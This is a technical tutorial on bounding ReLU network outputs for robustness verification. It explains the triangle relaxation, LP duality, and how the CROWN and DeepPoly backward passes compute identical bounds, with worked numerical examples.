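# Equivalence of CROWN, DeepPoly and dual linear-programming bounds for ReLU networks

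## The verification problem, the triangle relaxation and linear-programming duality

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in some set. The standard case is the robustness of an image classifier, which means that no small change to the pixels of a given image changes its label. Testing cannot prove this because there are too many possible images. An image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ images to try, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). A verifier instead computes a provable lower bound on the output. Much of the work concerns networks whose only nonlinear part is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function $\max(0,\cdot)$.

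Three methods for computing such bounds appeared in 2018 and January 2019. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, drew on convex optimisation. To train robust classifiers, they bounded a linear program through its dual, which they wrote as a "dual network" resembling backpropagation. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, came from machine-learning research on the smallest perturbation that can fool a classifier, and it also handles activation functions other than ReLU. Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly came from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. But Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex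 Relaxations*, call DeepPoly mathematically identical to CROWN, and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, recover CROWN from Wong and Kolter's dual by a suitable choice of slopes. Tools of this kind have won every recent edition of VNN-COMP, the field's international competition, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

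### The network and the specification

The notation here is Wong and Kolter's. Count the input as layer 1 and the output as layer $k$. The network takes an input vector $z_1$ and computes

$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i \quad (i=1,\dots,k-1), \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0) \quad (i=2,\dots,k-1),$$

where $W_i$ is a weight matrix, $b_i$ a bias vector, and the maximum acts on each coordinate separately. The number $\hat z_{i,j}$ is the *pre-activation* of neuron $j$ in layer $i$, the value entering its ReLU, and $z_{i,j}$ is the value leaving it. The last layer has no ReLU, so the output is $\hat z_k$. In a classifier it holds one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, so the same equations cover convolutional networks.

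The input set is a ball around a fixed point $x$: all $z_1$ with $\|z_1 - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which lets every coordinate move by at most $\epsilon$. The *specification* is a linear function of the output, with coefficient vector $c$, and the quantity of interest is its minimum over the ball,

$$p^* = \min_{\|z_1-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} c^\top \hat z_k .$$

To check robustness, we set $c$ to 1 at the true class, $-1$ at one rival class and 0 elsewhere. Then $c^\top\hat z_k$ is the true class's score minus the rival's, and a positive $p^*$ means that the true class scores higher than the rival on every input in the ball. A ten-class problem needs nine such minimisations, one for each rival. Other linear properties of the output can be checked the same way, because any constant term can go into the last bias.

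Any positive lower bound on $p^*$ proves the property, so we don't need to compute $p^*$ exactly. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the network may have an adversarial input in the ball or the bound may be loose. The exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for one example on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Researchers therefore look for lower bounds that are quick to compute and still tight enough to be positive.

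### Intermediate bounds

All three methods replace each ReLU with linear inequalities that depend on lower and upper bounds on its input. These *intermediate bounds*, $l_{i,j}$ and $u_{i,j}$, satisfy $l_{i,j}\le \hat z_{i,j}\le u_{i,j}$ for every network input in the ball.

Pre-activation bounds are easy to compute for the first hidden layer. Each pre-activation is a linear function $w^\top z_1 + b$ of the input, so over the ball it ranges exactly from $w^\top x + b - \epsilon\|w\|_1$ to $w^\top x + b + \epsilon\|w\|_1$. From the second hidden layer on, the pre-activations depend on ReLUs in earlier layers, which a verifier cannot relax until it has their bounds. It therefore bounds $\hat z_2$ first, uses those bounds to bound $\hat z_3$, and so on up to the output. At each step, the neuron being bounded is treated as the output of a shorter network. With $c$ equal to the unit vector $e_j$,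 a lower bound on the specification is $l_{i,j}$; with $c=-e_j$, the negative of the lower bound is $u_{i,j}$. The procedure that bounds the final output can therefore also produce every intermediate bound it needs, and Wong and Kolter use theirs in this way.

The drawback is that there are two sub-problems to solve for each hidden neuron. Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons, so it is important to solve each sub-problem quickly.

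Interval arithmetic gives the intermediate bounds with less computation. It passes a separate range for each neuron through the layers, ignoring the inputs that neurons share, and the resulting bounds can be too loose to use. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The first output stayed between 1.81 and 1.85, and their relaxation gave bounds close to that range, while interval arithmetic gave $-11.68$ to $13.47$. A wide range in an early layer also widens every range computed from it.

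### Stable and unstable neurons

Once a neuron has its bounds, it falls into one of three cases.

- If $u_{i,j}\le 0$, the ReLU outputs 0 throughout the ball. Write $\mathcal I_i^-$ for the set of these inactive neurons in layer $i$.
- If $l_{i,j}\ge 0$, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, $z_{i,j}=\hat z_{i,j}$. These active neurons form the set $\mathcal I_i^+$.
- If $l_{i,j}<0<u_{i,j}$, some inputs in the ball may switch the neuron on and others off. These neurons form the set $\mathcal I_i$.

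Neurons of the first two kinds are *stable*, and a linear equation describes each of them exactly. The neurons in $\mathcal I_i$ are *unstable*, and the verifier approximates only these. If a network had no unstable neurons for a given ball, it would be a single linear function on that ball, and one formula would give $p^*$. Tighter intermediate bounds therefore help by making some unstable neurons stable and narrowing the range of the rest.

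### The triangle relaxation

Take one unstable neuron and drop its indices. On the interval $[l,u]$ the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from $(l,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and one from $(0,0)$ to $(u,u)$. No set of linear inequalities can describe this bent line exactly, because the points satisfying linear inequalities always form a convex set. The best that such inequalities can do is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set containing it, and the hull of the two segments is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. Each side of the triangle gives one inequality. The two lower sides lie on the lines $z=0$ and $z=\hat z$. The upper side joins $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$, so it has slope $u/(u-l)$ and vanishes at $\hat z=l$. Hence

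$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge \hat z,\qquad z\le \frac{u(\hat z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three inequalities also imply $l\le\hat z\le u$, because the first and third give $\hat z\ge l$ and the second and third give $\hat z\le u$.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gave these inequalities, and recent papers such as *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) still credit the relaxation to it. Ehlers used the relaxation in an exact solver, Planet, in which a Boolean satisfiability search tries on/off settings for the ReLUs and a linear program rules out infeasible settings early. Ehlers computed the first intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic, then tightened them by minimising and maximising each neuron's value over the relaxed network. This step could be repeated with the improved bounds. Wong and Kolter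 used the relaxation without the search.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the verification problem into a linear program, the *triangle LP*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & c^\top \hat z_k \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x-\epsilon\le z_1\le x+\epsilon, \\
& W_i z_i+b_i=\hat z_{i+1}, && 1\le i\le k-1, \\
& z_{i,j}=0, && j\in\mathcal I_i^-, \\
& z_{i,j}=\hat z_{i,j}, && j\in\mathcal I_i^+, \\
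& z_{i,j}\ge 0,\quad z_{i,j}\ge\hat z_{i,j}, && j\in\mathcal I_i, \\
& (u_{i,j}-l_{i,j})\,z_{i,j}-u_{i,j}\hat z_{i,j}\le -u_{i,j}l_{i,j}, && j\in\mathcal I_i,
\end{aligned}
$$

where the last four lines hold for each hidden layer $i=2,\dots,k-1$. The final inequality is the upper side of the triangle multiplied through by $u-l$. Write $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ for the optimum. The program depends on the intermediate bounds, so $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ has a definite value only once those are fixed.

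Salman and colleagues add the constraints $l_{i,j}\le\hat z_{i,j}\le u_{i,j}$ to the program for every hidden neuron. These are redundant for unstable neurons, as just shown, but for stable neurons they can shrink the feasible set if the bounds came from a sharper method than the program itself. Here, "triangle LP" refers to Wong and Kolter's version, which omits these constraints.

Every run of the network satisfies all the constraints, so the program minimises over a set that includes the true behaviours, and therefore $p_{\mathrm{LP}}\le p^*$. The inequality is often strict even though each triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of its own neuron. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, attributes this gap to relaxing neurons one at a time, which drops the dependencies between them. Two neurons with the same inputs cannot vary independently, but their triangles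 do not encode this restriction. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes $\max(x,y)$ in such a way that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box.

### Weak and strong duality

An LP solver could find $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$, but Wong and Kolter considered it impractical to run one for every image and every rival class when the network is sizeable. Duality gives a lower bound on $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ without the need to solve the program.

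Suppose we want to minimise $3v$ subject to $v\ge 1$, $2v\ge 5$ and $v\ge 0$. Adding the first two constraints gives $3v\ge 6$, so the minimum is at least 6. Multiplying the first constraint by 3 gives only $3v\ge 3$, while multiplying the second by 1.5 gives $3v\ge 7.5$, which $v=2.5$ attains. In general, any multipliers $\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge 0$ with $\lambda_1+2\lambda_2\le 3$ give the lower bound $\lambda_1+5\lambda_2$, because the combined left-hand side $(\lambda_1+2\lambda_2)v$ never exceeds $3v$. Finding the best such bound is itself a linear program, called the *dual* of the original, or *primal*, problem.

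The general statement is just as short. For the primal problem of minimising $q^\top v$ subject to $Av\ge d$ and $v\ge 0$, the dual is to maximise $d^\top\lambda$ subject to $A^\top\lambda\le q$ and $\lambda\ge 0$. For any $v$ and $\lambda$ that satisfy their respective constraints,

$$d^\top\lambda\;\le\;(Av)^\top\lambda\;=\;v^\top(A^\top\lambda)\;\le\;q^\top v .$$

This is *weak duality*. The *Convex Optimization Notes* spell out the consequence that matters for verification: every dual feasible vector gives a valid lower bound on the primal objective, whether or not it is optimal. A verifier may pick its multipliers by a rule of thumb, or improve them for a while and stop when time runs out. A poor choice costs tightness and never soundness. (Soundness here assumes valid intermediate bounds and exact arithmetic; Singh and colleagues take care of floating-point rounding separately.)

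*Strong duality* adds that for a linear program with a finite optimum, the best dual value equals the primal optimum. The triangle LP has a finite optimum because running the network on any input in the ball gives a feasible point, and the input ball and the triangles bound every variable. So some choice of multipliers yields exactly $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$, and no choice yields more. Salman and colleagues extend the result to relaxations with curved bounding functions, where the proof is longer.

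A network with one input shows how the quantities relate. Let the input $t$ range over $[-1,1]$, let two hidden neurons have pre-activations $t$ and $t+\tfrac12$, and let the output be $z_{2,1}-z_{2,2}+0.8$. For $t\ge 0$ the output is constant at 0.3 and for negative $t$ it is higher, so $p^*=0.3$ and the output is always positive. Both neurons are unstable, with ranges $[-1,1]$ and $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac32]$. The objective pushes $z_{2,2}$ up to the top of its triangle, $z_{2,2}\le\tfrac34(t+1)$, and pushes $z_{2,1}$ down onto its two lower lines. Give the line $z_{2,1}\ge t$ a multiplier $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and the line $z_{2,1}\ge 0$ the remaining $1-\alpha$. Together they say $z_{2,1}\ge\alpha t$, a single lower line through the origin whose slope $\alpha$ is the *lower slope*. The output is then at least

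$$\alpha t-\tfrac34(t+1)+0.8\;=\;(\alpha-\tfrac34)\,t+0.05\;\ge\;0.05-|\alpha-\tfrac34| .$$

With $\alpha=0$ the bound is $-0.7$, and with $\alpha=1$ it is $-0.2$. Both bounds are valid, but neither proves that the output is positive. With $\alpha=\tfrac34$ the bound is 0.05, which does prove it. This is also the triangle LP's optimum, reached at $t=0$, where the LP allows $z_{2,2}=0.75$ although the real neuron outputs 0.5. No choice of multipliers can bring the bound closer to 0.3.

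CROWN and DeepPoly likewise commit to one lower line for each unstable neuron before they carry a bound back from the output to the input, in what is called the backward pass. Write $p_{\mathrm{back}}$ for the number they return. The three quantities then stand in the order

$$p_{\mathrm{back}}\;\le\;p_{\mathrm{LP}}\;\le\;p^* .$$

The right-hand inequality holds for any valid intermediate bounds. The left-hand inequality requires the backward pass and the triangle LP to use the same intermediate bounds, because a backward pass with tight bounds can return a higher value than a triangle LP built on loose ones.

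## How CROWN and DeepPoly carry a bound backwards

The verifier computes $p_{\mathrm{back}}$ in one sweep from the network's output to its input. At each step, it has a linear function of one layer's values that is a lower bound on the specification $c^\top\hat z_k$ over the input ball, and it replaces this with a linear function of the values one step earlier. The last replacement leaves a linear function of the input alone, which is easy to minimise. Zhang and colleagues wrote the sweep for CROWN as a matrix recursion, and Singh and colleagues wrote it for DeepPoly as repeated substitution into a list of inequalities. We start with the matrix version because it is shorter.

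### The sign rule at a ReLU layer

Suppose the sweep has reached the outputs of hidden layer $i$, and the verifier has a term $a^\top z_i$ to bound from below. For each unstable neuron it has two lines,

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,\hat z_{i,j}\;\le\; z_{i,j}\;\le\; s_{i,j}\,(\hat z_{i,j}-l_{i,j}),\qquad s_{i,j}=\frac{u_{i,j}}{u_{i,j}-l_{i,j}} .$$

The upper line is the upper side of the triangle, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the lower slope.

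Only unstable neurons require a choice between the two lines, and that choice depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient $a_j$. The lower line gives the lower bound when $a_j\ge 0$, and the upper line gives it when $a_j<0$, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction. For example, if $l=-2$ and $u=2$, then $3z\ge 3\alpha\hat z$, while $-3z\ge -1.5\,(\hat z+2)=-1.5\,\hat z-3$.

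Put the chosen slopes on the diagonal of a matrix $D_i$:

$$(D_i)_{jj}=\begin{cases}1 & j\in\mathcal I_i^+,\\ 0 & j\in\mathcal I_i^-,\\ \alpha_{i,j} & j\in\mathcal I_i,\ a_j\ge 0,\\ s_{i,j} & j\in\mathcal I_i,\ a_j<0.\end{cases}$$

Adding up the inequalities for all neurons in the layer gives

$$a^\top z_i\;\ge\;a^\top D_i\,\hat z_i+r_i,\qquad r_i=-\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i,\;a_j<0}a_j\,s_{i,j}\,l_{i,j} .$$

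The constant $r_i$ comes only from the intercepts of the upper lines, because the lower lines have no intercept. It is never positive, since both $a_j$ and $l_{i,j}$ are negative in every term of the sum. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states the inequality in this compact form as a lemma. The free slopes appear in $D_i$ only for unstable neurons with non-negative coefficients.

Two sources misstate the rule. In the prose of an appendix, Salman and colleagues give the upper bound the lower line's coefficients and the lower bound the upper line's, although the matrix definition that follows is correct. One slide in Zhang's *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) reverses the two cases.

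Salman and colleagues call the procedure greedy because it assumes the worst case for each neuron independently of the others. One input may push a neuron onto its upper line and a quite different input may push its neighbour there, but the bound is computed as if both happened at once.

### The complete pass

The remaining step, through the weights, loses nothing. Substituting $\hat z_{i+1}=W_iz_i+b_i$ into a linear function of $\hat z_{i+1}$ gives a linear function of $z_i$ with exactly the same value. Write $\hat a_i$ for the coefficients on the pre-activations $\hat z_i$, and $a_i$ for the coefficients on the outputs $z_i$. The pass is then

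$$\hat a_k=c,\qquad a_i=W_i^\top\hat a_{i+1}\quad(i=k-1,\dots,1),\qquad \hat a_i=D_i\,a_i\quad(i=k-1,\dots,2).$$

Each step through the weights leaves behind a constant $\hat a_{i+1}^\top b_i$, and each step through a ReLU layer leaves behind $r_i$. When the recursion reaches the input,

$$c^\top\hat z_k\;\ge\;a_1^\top z_1+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\hat a_{i+1}^\top b_i+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}r_i$$

for every $z_1$ in the ball. Salman and colleagues remark on how strong this statement is, since a single linear function of the input now lies below a non-linear network throughout the ball.

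The verifier cannot prepare the matrices $D_i$ in advance, because they depend on the signs of the entries of $a_i$, and $a_i$ depends on all the later weights and all the lines already chosen. These signs match those of the entries of $W_i$ only in the last hidden layer, when the specification is a single output. Zhang and colleagues call the entries of $a_i$ "equivalent weights", because after each replacement the bound has the same form as the output of a shorter network with new weights and a new bias. Their proof repeats one argument until no layers remain.

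The recursion resembles backpropagation, which also multiplies by $W_i^\top$ and then by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for neurons that are off. If $\epsilon=0$ and the intermediate bounds are exact, then $l=u$ for every neuron, none is unstable, and $a_1$ is the ordinary gradient of the specification with respect to the input. Zhang therefore describes CROWN as a "generalized" gradient, which takes about as much computation as backpropagation once the intermediate bounds are available.

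### Concretization

To get a number, the verifier minimises the final linear function over the input set, a step called concretization. Over the ball $\|z_1-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ each coordinate moves independently, and the worst choice moves coordinate $j$ by $\epsilon$ against the sign of $a_{1,j}$. Hence

$$p_{\mathrm{back}}\;=\;a_1^\top x-\epsilon\,\|a_1\|_1+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\hat a_{i+1}^\top b_i+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}r_i .$$

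The $\ell_1$ norm appears here because it is the dual norm of $\ell_\infty$. The dual norm of a vector $a$ is the largest value of $a^\top y$ over all $y$ with norm at most 1. Zhang and colleagues treat every $\ell_p$ ball with $p\ge 1$ in the same way, replacing $\|a_1\|_1$ by $\|a_1\|_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$. The bound uses the $\ell_2$ norm of $a_1$ for an $\ell_2$ ball, and the largest absolute entry of $a_1$ for an $\ell_1$ ball. The backward recursion is the same for all of these balls, but the intermediate bounds inside it change because they come from passes that also end by minimising over the ball.

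### Intermediate bounds and the cost in depth

Every $D_i$ depends on the intermediate bounds of layer $i$, which CROWN computes layer by layer with the same procedure. Bounding the first hidden layer requires only concretization, the second requires backward passes through one ReLU layer, the third through two, and so on up to the output.

The verifier can bound all neurons of a layer at once by starting from the identity matrix instead of the vector $c$, so that each row of the result belongs to one neuron. Because signs differ between rows, the rows need different lines, and a single diagonal matrix can't hold all the slopes. Zhang and colleagues therefore store the slopes in a full matrix, with one row for each neuron to be bounded, and multiply entry by entry. They also run separate recursions for the lower and upper bounds. In Fast-Lin, the predecessor of CROWN, the lower line is parallel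 to the upper line, so both recursions produce the same coefficients and one is enough. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison on large networks, CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

Suppose the network has $m$ weight matrices and $n$ neurons in every layer. Passing $n$ rows back through one weight matrix takes $O(n^3)$ operations. Bounding the outputs of the $k$th matrix from one side, above or below, takes $k-1$ such products. Over all layers this adds up to $m(m-1)/2$ products per side, which is 45 for ten matrices and 190 for twenty. The total is therefore $O(m^2n^3)$ operations, which is quadratic in depth, whereas running the network or backpropagating through it is linear in depth. The final pass for one specification carries only a single row, so it takes $O(mn^2)$ operations.

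DeepPoly has the same computational complexity, since Singh and colleagues give $O(n^2m)$ for bounding one variable and there are roughly $nm$ variables to bound. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) writes DeepPoly's substitutions as matrix products and arrives at the same order. It also reports that standard GPU matrix routines ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. Zhang and colleagues computed a certified bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

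Singh and colleagues point out that one can stop the pass at any earlier layer and insert the known intervals there, or substitute all the way to the input only for selected neurons. Salman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every pass stops after one layer and the method reduces to interval arithmetic.

The intermediate bounds also depend on $\epsilon$, so changing the radius changes the lines for every unstable neuron. Zhang and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius they could certify for each image, recomputing the bounds of all layers at each trial value.

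### DeepPoly's abstract domain

DeepPoly treats the network as a program and analyses it by abstract interpretation, which requires an *abstract domain*. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) divides a domain into *abstract elements*, symbolic objects that each represent an infinite set of points, and *abstract transformers*, which overapproximate the effect of one program step on an element. The classical Polyhedra domain allows arbitrary linear inequalities among the variables. It suits ordinary programs better than neural networks, which have many non-linear assignments and usually no loops. On a network with thousands of neurons, the number of inequalities can grow exponentially.

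The DeepPoly domain restricts the inequalities severely. It splits each hidden neuron into two variables, one for the value entering the ReLU and one for the value leaving it, and numbers all variables in the order in which the program assigns them. Each variable $x_h$ then carries four items:

- a lower polyhedral constraint $a_h^{\le}$, a linear function of earlier variables that is at most $x_h$;
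- an upper polyhedral constraint $a_h^{\ge}$, a linear function of earlier variables that is at least $x_h$;
- two numbers $l_h$ and $u_h$, the ends of a concrete interval.

An element over $N$ variables thus has exactly $2N$ polyhedral constraints. It represents the set of points that satisfy all of them,

$$\gamma(a)=\{x\in\mathbb R^N:\;a_h^{\le}(x)\le x_h\le a_h^{\ge}(x)\ \text{ for all } h\}.$$

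Singh and colleagues call this set the concretization of the element, a standard term in abstract interpretation. "Concretization" also has a different meaning, the final minimisation over the input ball.

The *domain invariant* requires the box $\prod_h[l_h,u_h]$ to contain $\gamma(a)$, although the intervals are not part of the definition of $\gamma(a)$. A transformer can therefore look up a variable's range instead of recomputing it from the constraints. The ReLU transformer, for example, reads two stored numbers and runs in constant time.

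#### The ReLU transformer

Consider the assignment $x_h\leftarrow\max(0,x_g)$. If $u_g\le 0$, the transformer sets both constraints of $x_h$ to 0. If $l_g\ge 0$, it sets both to $x_g$. Neither case loses anything. If $l_g<0<u_g$, it sets

$$a_h^{\ge}(x)=\frac{u_g(x_g-l_g)}{u_g-l_g},\qquad a_h^{\le}(x)=\lambda x_g,$$

with $\lambda$ equal to 0 or 1. These are the two lines from the sign rule, and $\lambda$ is the lower slope. Any value between 0 and 1 would also be sound, as Singh and colleagues note, but they pick whichever of the two end values leaves the smaller area between the lines.

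Calculating the area for a general slope shows why the end values suffice. Between $l_g$ and $u_g$, the region enclosed by the two lines has area

$$\tfrac12\,(u_g-l_g)\bigl(u_g-\lambda\,(u_g+l_g)\bigr),$$

which is linear in $\lambda$ and so takes its minimum at an end of $[0,1]$. The minimum is at $\lambda=1$ when $u_g>-l_g$ and at $\lambda=0$ when $u_g<-l_g$. When $u_g=-l_g$ all slopes give the same area, and DeepPoly takes 0. CROWN's adaptive rule minimises the same area but takes slope 1 in a tie. The area is only a rule of thumb, since it ignores the coefficients that the neuron will meet in later passes.

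The concrete interval for $x_h$ becomes $[\lambda l_g,u_g]$. For $\lambda=1$ its lower end is negative, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number, because the transformer drops the constraint $x_h\ge 0$ and the remaining constraints allow negative values of $x_h$. Setting the lower end to 0 would exclude those values and break the invariant.

#### The affine transformer

For an assignment $x_h\leftarrow v+\sum_{g<h}w_gx_g$, the transformer sets both polyhedral constraints to the right-hand side, which is exact. Almost all the work goes into the concrete interval. To find $l_h$, DeepPoly starts from the lower constraint and repeatedly replaces variables by their own constraints. If the current expression is $v'+\sum_g w'_gx_g$, the next one is

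$$v'+\sum_g\Bigl(\max(0,w'_g)\,a_g^{\le}(x)+\min(w'_g,0)\,a_g^{\ge}(x)\Bigr).$$

Singh and colleagues call this *back-substitution*. Only one of the two products is non-zero for any variable, so the formula applies the sign rule again, replacing each variable with its lower constraint if its coefficient is positive and its upper constraint if it is negative. The input variables have constant constraints, the ends of their ranges, so substituting these leaves a number. The same procedure with the two constraints swapped gives the upper end $u_h$. Soundness follows by induction over the substitutions, since each new expression is at most the previous one and therefore at most $x_h$.

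### Why each variable has only one lower constraint

The triangle has two lower sides, but Singh and colleagues let the transformer keep only one, because keeping both would multiply the number of constraints during substitution. If $x_5$ and $x_6$ each had two lower constraints, then $x_7=x_5+x_6$ would have four, one for each combination. An affine expression with $p$ positive and $n$ negative coefficients on such variables would have $2^p$ lower and $2^n$ upper constraints. A neuron with positive weights on 50 unstable neurons would therefore have more than $10^{15}$ lower constraints after one layer.

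This growth comes from eliminating variables, not from the triangle itself. The triangle LP keeps every hidden variable and the solver handles the inequalities jointly, so three inequalities for each unstable neuron are enough. Back-substitution removes the hidden variables one layer at a time, so it needs no LP solver. However, the verifier has to choose one lower line for each unstable neuron before it is clear which line would give the better bound.

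### A two-input network worked by hand

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. Both inputs range over $[-1,1]$. Written as a program, the network is

$$\begin{aligned}
&x_3=x_1+x_2, && x_4=x_1-x_2, && x_5=\max(0,x_3), && x_6=\max(0,x_4),\\
&x_7=x_5+x_6, && x_8=x_5-x_6, && x_9=\max(0,x_7), && x_{10}=\max(0,x_8),\\
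&x_{11}=x_9+x_{10}+1, && x_{12}=x_{10}.
\end{aligned}$$

DeepPoly processes the variables in order and produces these constraints and intervals:

| Variable | Lower constraint | Upper constraint | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ | $[-2,2]$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_1-x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ | $[-2,2]$ |
| $x_5$ | $0$ | $0.5x_3+1$ | $[0,2]$ |
| $x_6$ | $0$ | $0.5x_4+1$ | $[0,2]$ |
| $x_7$ | $x_5+x_6$ | $x_5+x_6$ | $[0,3]$ |
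| $x_8$ | $x_5-x_6$ | $x_5-x_6$ | $[-2,2]$ |
| $x_9$ | $x_7$ | $x_7$ | $[0,3]$ |
| $x_{10}$ | $0$ | $0.5x_8+1$ | $[0,2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $x_9+x_{10}+1$ | $x_9+x_{10}+1$ | $[1,5.5]$ |
| $x_{12}$ | $x_{10}$ | $x_{10}$ | $[0,2]$ |

The variables $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_8$ all have the range $[-2,2]$, so the two areas are equal and the lower slope is 0 at each of the three unstable neurons.

The interval for $x_7$ shows what back-substitution gains. Adding the intervals of $x_5$ and $x_6$ would give an upper bound of 4. Substituting their upper constraints gives

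$$x_7\;\le\;0.5x_3+0.5x_4+2\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3 .$$

The input $x_2$ enters $x_3$ and $x_4$ with opposite signs and cancels, which interval arithmetic does not account for. The true maximum of $x_7$ is 2. For the lower bound, both coefficients are positive, so the lower constraints apply and give $x_7\ge 0+0=0$, which is exact. This bound also makes the ReLU from $x_7$ to $x_9$ stable, so the analysis loses no precision there.

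For the upper bound on $x_{11}$, every coefficient met on the way back is positive, so each substitution uses an upper constraint:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{11}&=x_9+x_{10}+1\\
&\le x_7+0.5x_8+2\\
&=1.5x_5+0.5x_6+2\\
&\le 0.75x_3+0.25x_4+4\\
&=x_1+0.5x_2+4\;\le\;5.5 .
\end{aligned}$$

The true maximum is 5, at $x_1=x_2=1$. The linear bound reaches 5.5 at the same corner because the upper lines overestimate there. At that input, $x_6$ is 0, but its upper constraint allows 1.

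DeepPoly proves that the first output always exceeds the second by adding a variable $x_{13}=x_{11}-x_{12}$ and back-substituting its constraints. The two copies of $x_{10}$ cancel before the analysis relaxes anything, leaving $x_{13}=x_9+1$ with interval $[1,4]$, so the property holds. Comparing the two outputs' separate intervals gives only $x_{11}-x_{12}\ge 1-2=-1$, which is too weak to prove it. Zhang and colleagues note the same improvement for CROWN, where one subtracts the rival class's row from the true class's row in the last weight matrix before starting the backward pass. The specification vector $c$ performs this subtraction automatically.

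### The same bound as a matrix pass

In the notation of the backward pass, the example has $k=4$ and

$$W_1=W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=b_2=0,\quad b_3=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pre-activations are $\hat z_2=(x_3,x_4)$, $\hat z_3=(x_7,x_8)$ and $\hat z_4=(x_{11},x_{12})$. The recursion computes lower bounds, so an upper bound on $x_{11}$ comes from a lower bound on $-x_{11}$, with $c=(-1,0)^\top$. The intermediate bounds are those in the table. CROWN's own tie rule would choose slope 1 and change these bounds, so the comparison uses slope 0.

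Starting from $\hat a_4=(-1,0)^\top$, the step through $W_3$ gives

$$a_3=W_3^\top\hat a_4=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat a_4^\top b_3=-1 .$$

The first neuron of this layer is active and has slope 1. The second is unstable with a negative coefficient, so it takes the upper line with slope $2/(2+2)=\tfrac12$:

$$D_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat a_3=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad r_3=-(-1)\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(-2)=-1 .$$

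In the first hidden layer both neurons are unstable, and again both coefficients are negative:

$$a_2=W_2^\top\hat a_3=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac32\\-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad D_2=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat a_2=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac34\\-\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\qquad r_2=-\tfrac32-\tfrac12=-2 .$$

The last step through the weights gives $a_1=W_1^\top\hat a_2=(-1,-\tfrac12)^\top$. The constants add up to $-1-1-2=-4$, so

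$$-x_{11}\;\ge\;-x_1-\tfrac12x_2-4 .$$

This is DeepPoly's inequality with its sign reversed. The ball has centre 0 and radius 1, and $\|a_1\|_1=1.5$, so concretization gives $-x_{11}\ge-1.5-4=-5.5$.

This pass uses no lower line. The lower slope of 0 affects the result only through the intermediate bounds, where it gives $x_7$ a lower bound of 0 and so keeps that neuron stable.

### A dictionary between the two papers

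Salman and colleagues observe that CROWN and DeepPoly use the same relaxation and return numerically identical bounds, as one can see by translating between the papers' notations. The table below gives the translation for a ReLU in hidden layer $i$ with input $x_g$ and output $x_h$. Zhang and colleagues number layers from the first weight matrix, so their neuron indices are one lower than those here.

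| Role | Notation here | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | $\hat z_{i,j}$ | $\mathbf y^{(i-1)}_j$ | $x_g$ |
| ReLU output | $z_{i,j}$ | $[\Phi_{i-1}(\mathbf x)]_j$ | $x_h$ |
| Intermediate bounds | $l_{i,j},\,u_{i,j}$ | $\mathbf l^{(i-1)}_j,\,\mathbf u^{(i-1)}_j$ | $l_g,\,u_g$ |
| Upper line | $s_{i,j}(\hat z_{i,j}-l_{i,j})$ | $\alpha_U(y+\beta_U)$ with $\beta_U=-\mathbf l$ | $a_h^{\ge}$ |
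| Lower line | $\alpha_{i,j}\hat z_{i,j}$ | $\alpha_L\,y$ | $a_h^{\le}=\lambda x_g$ |
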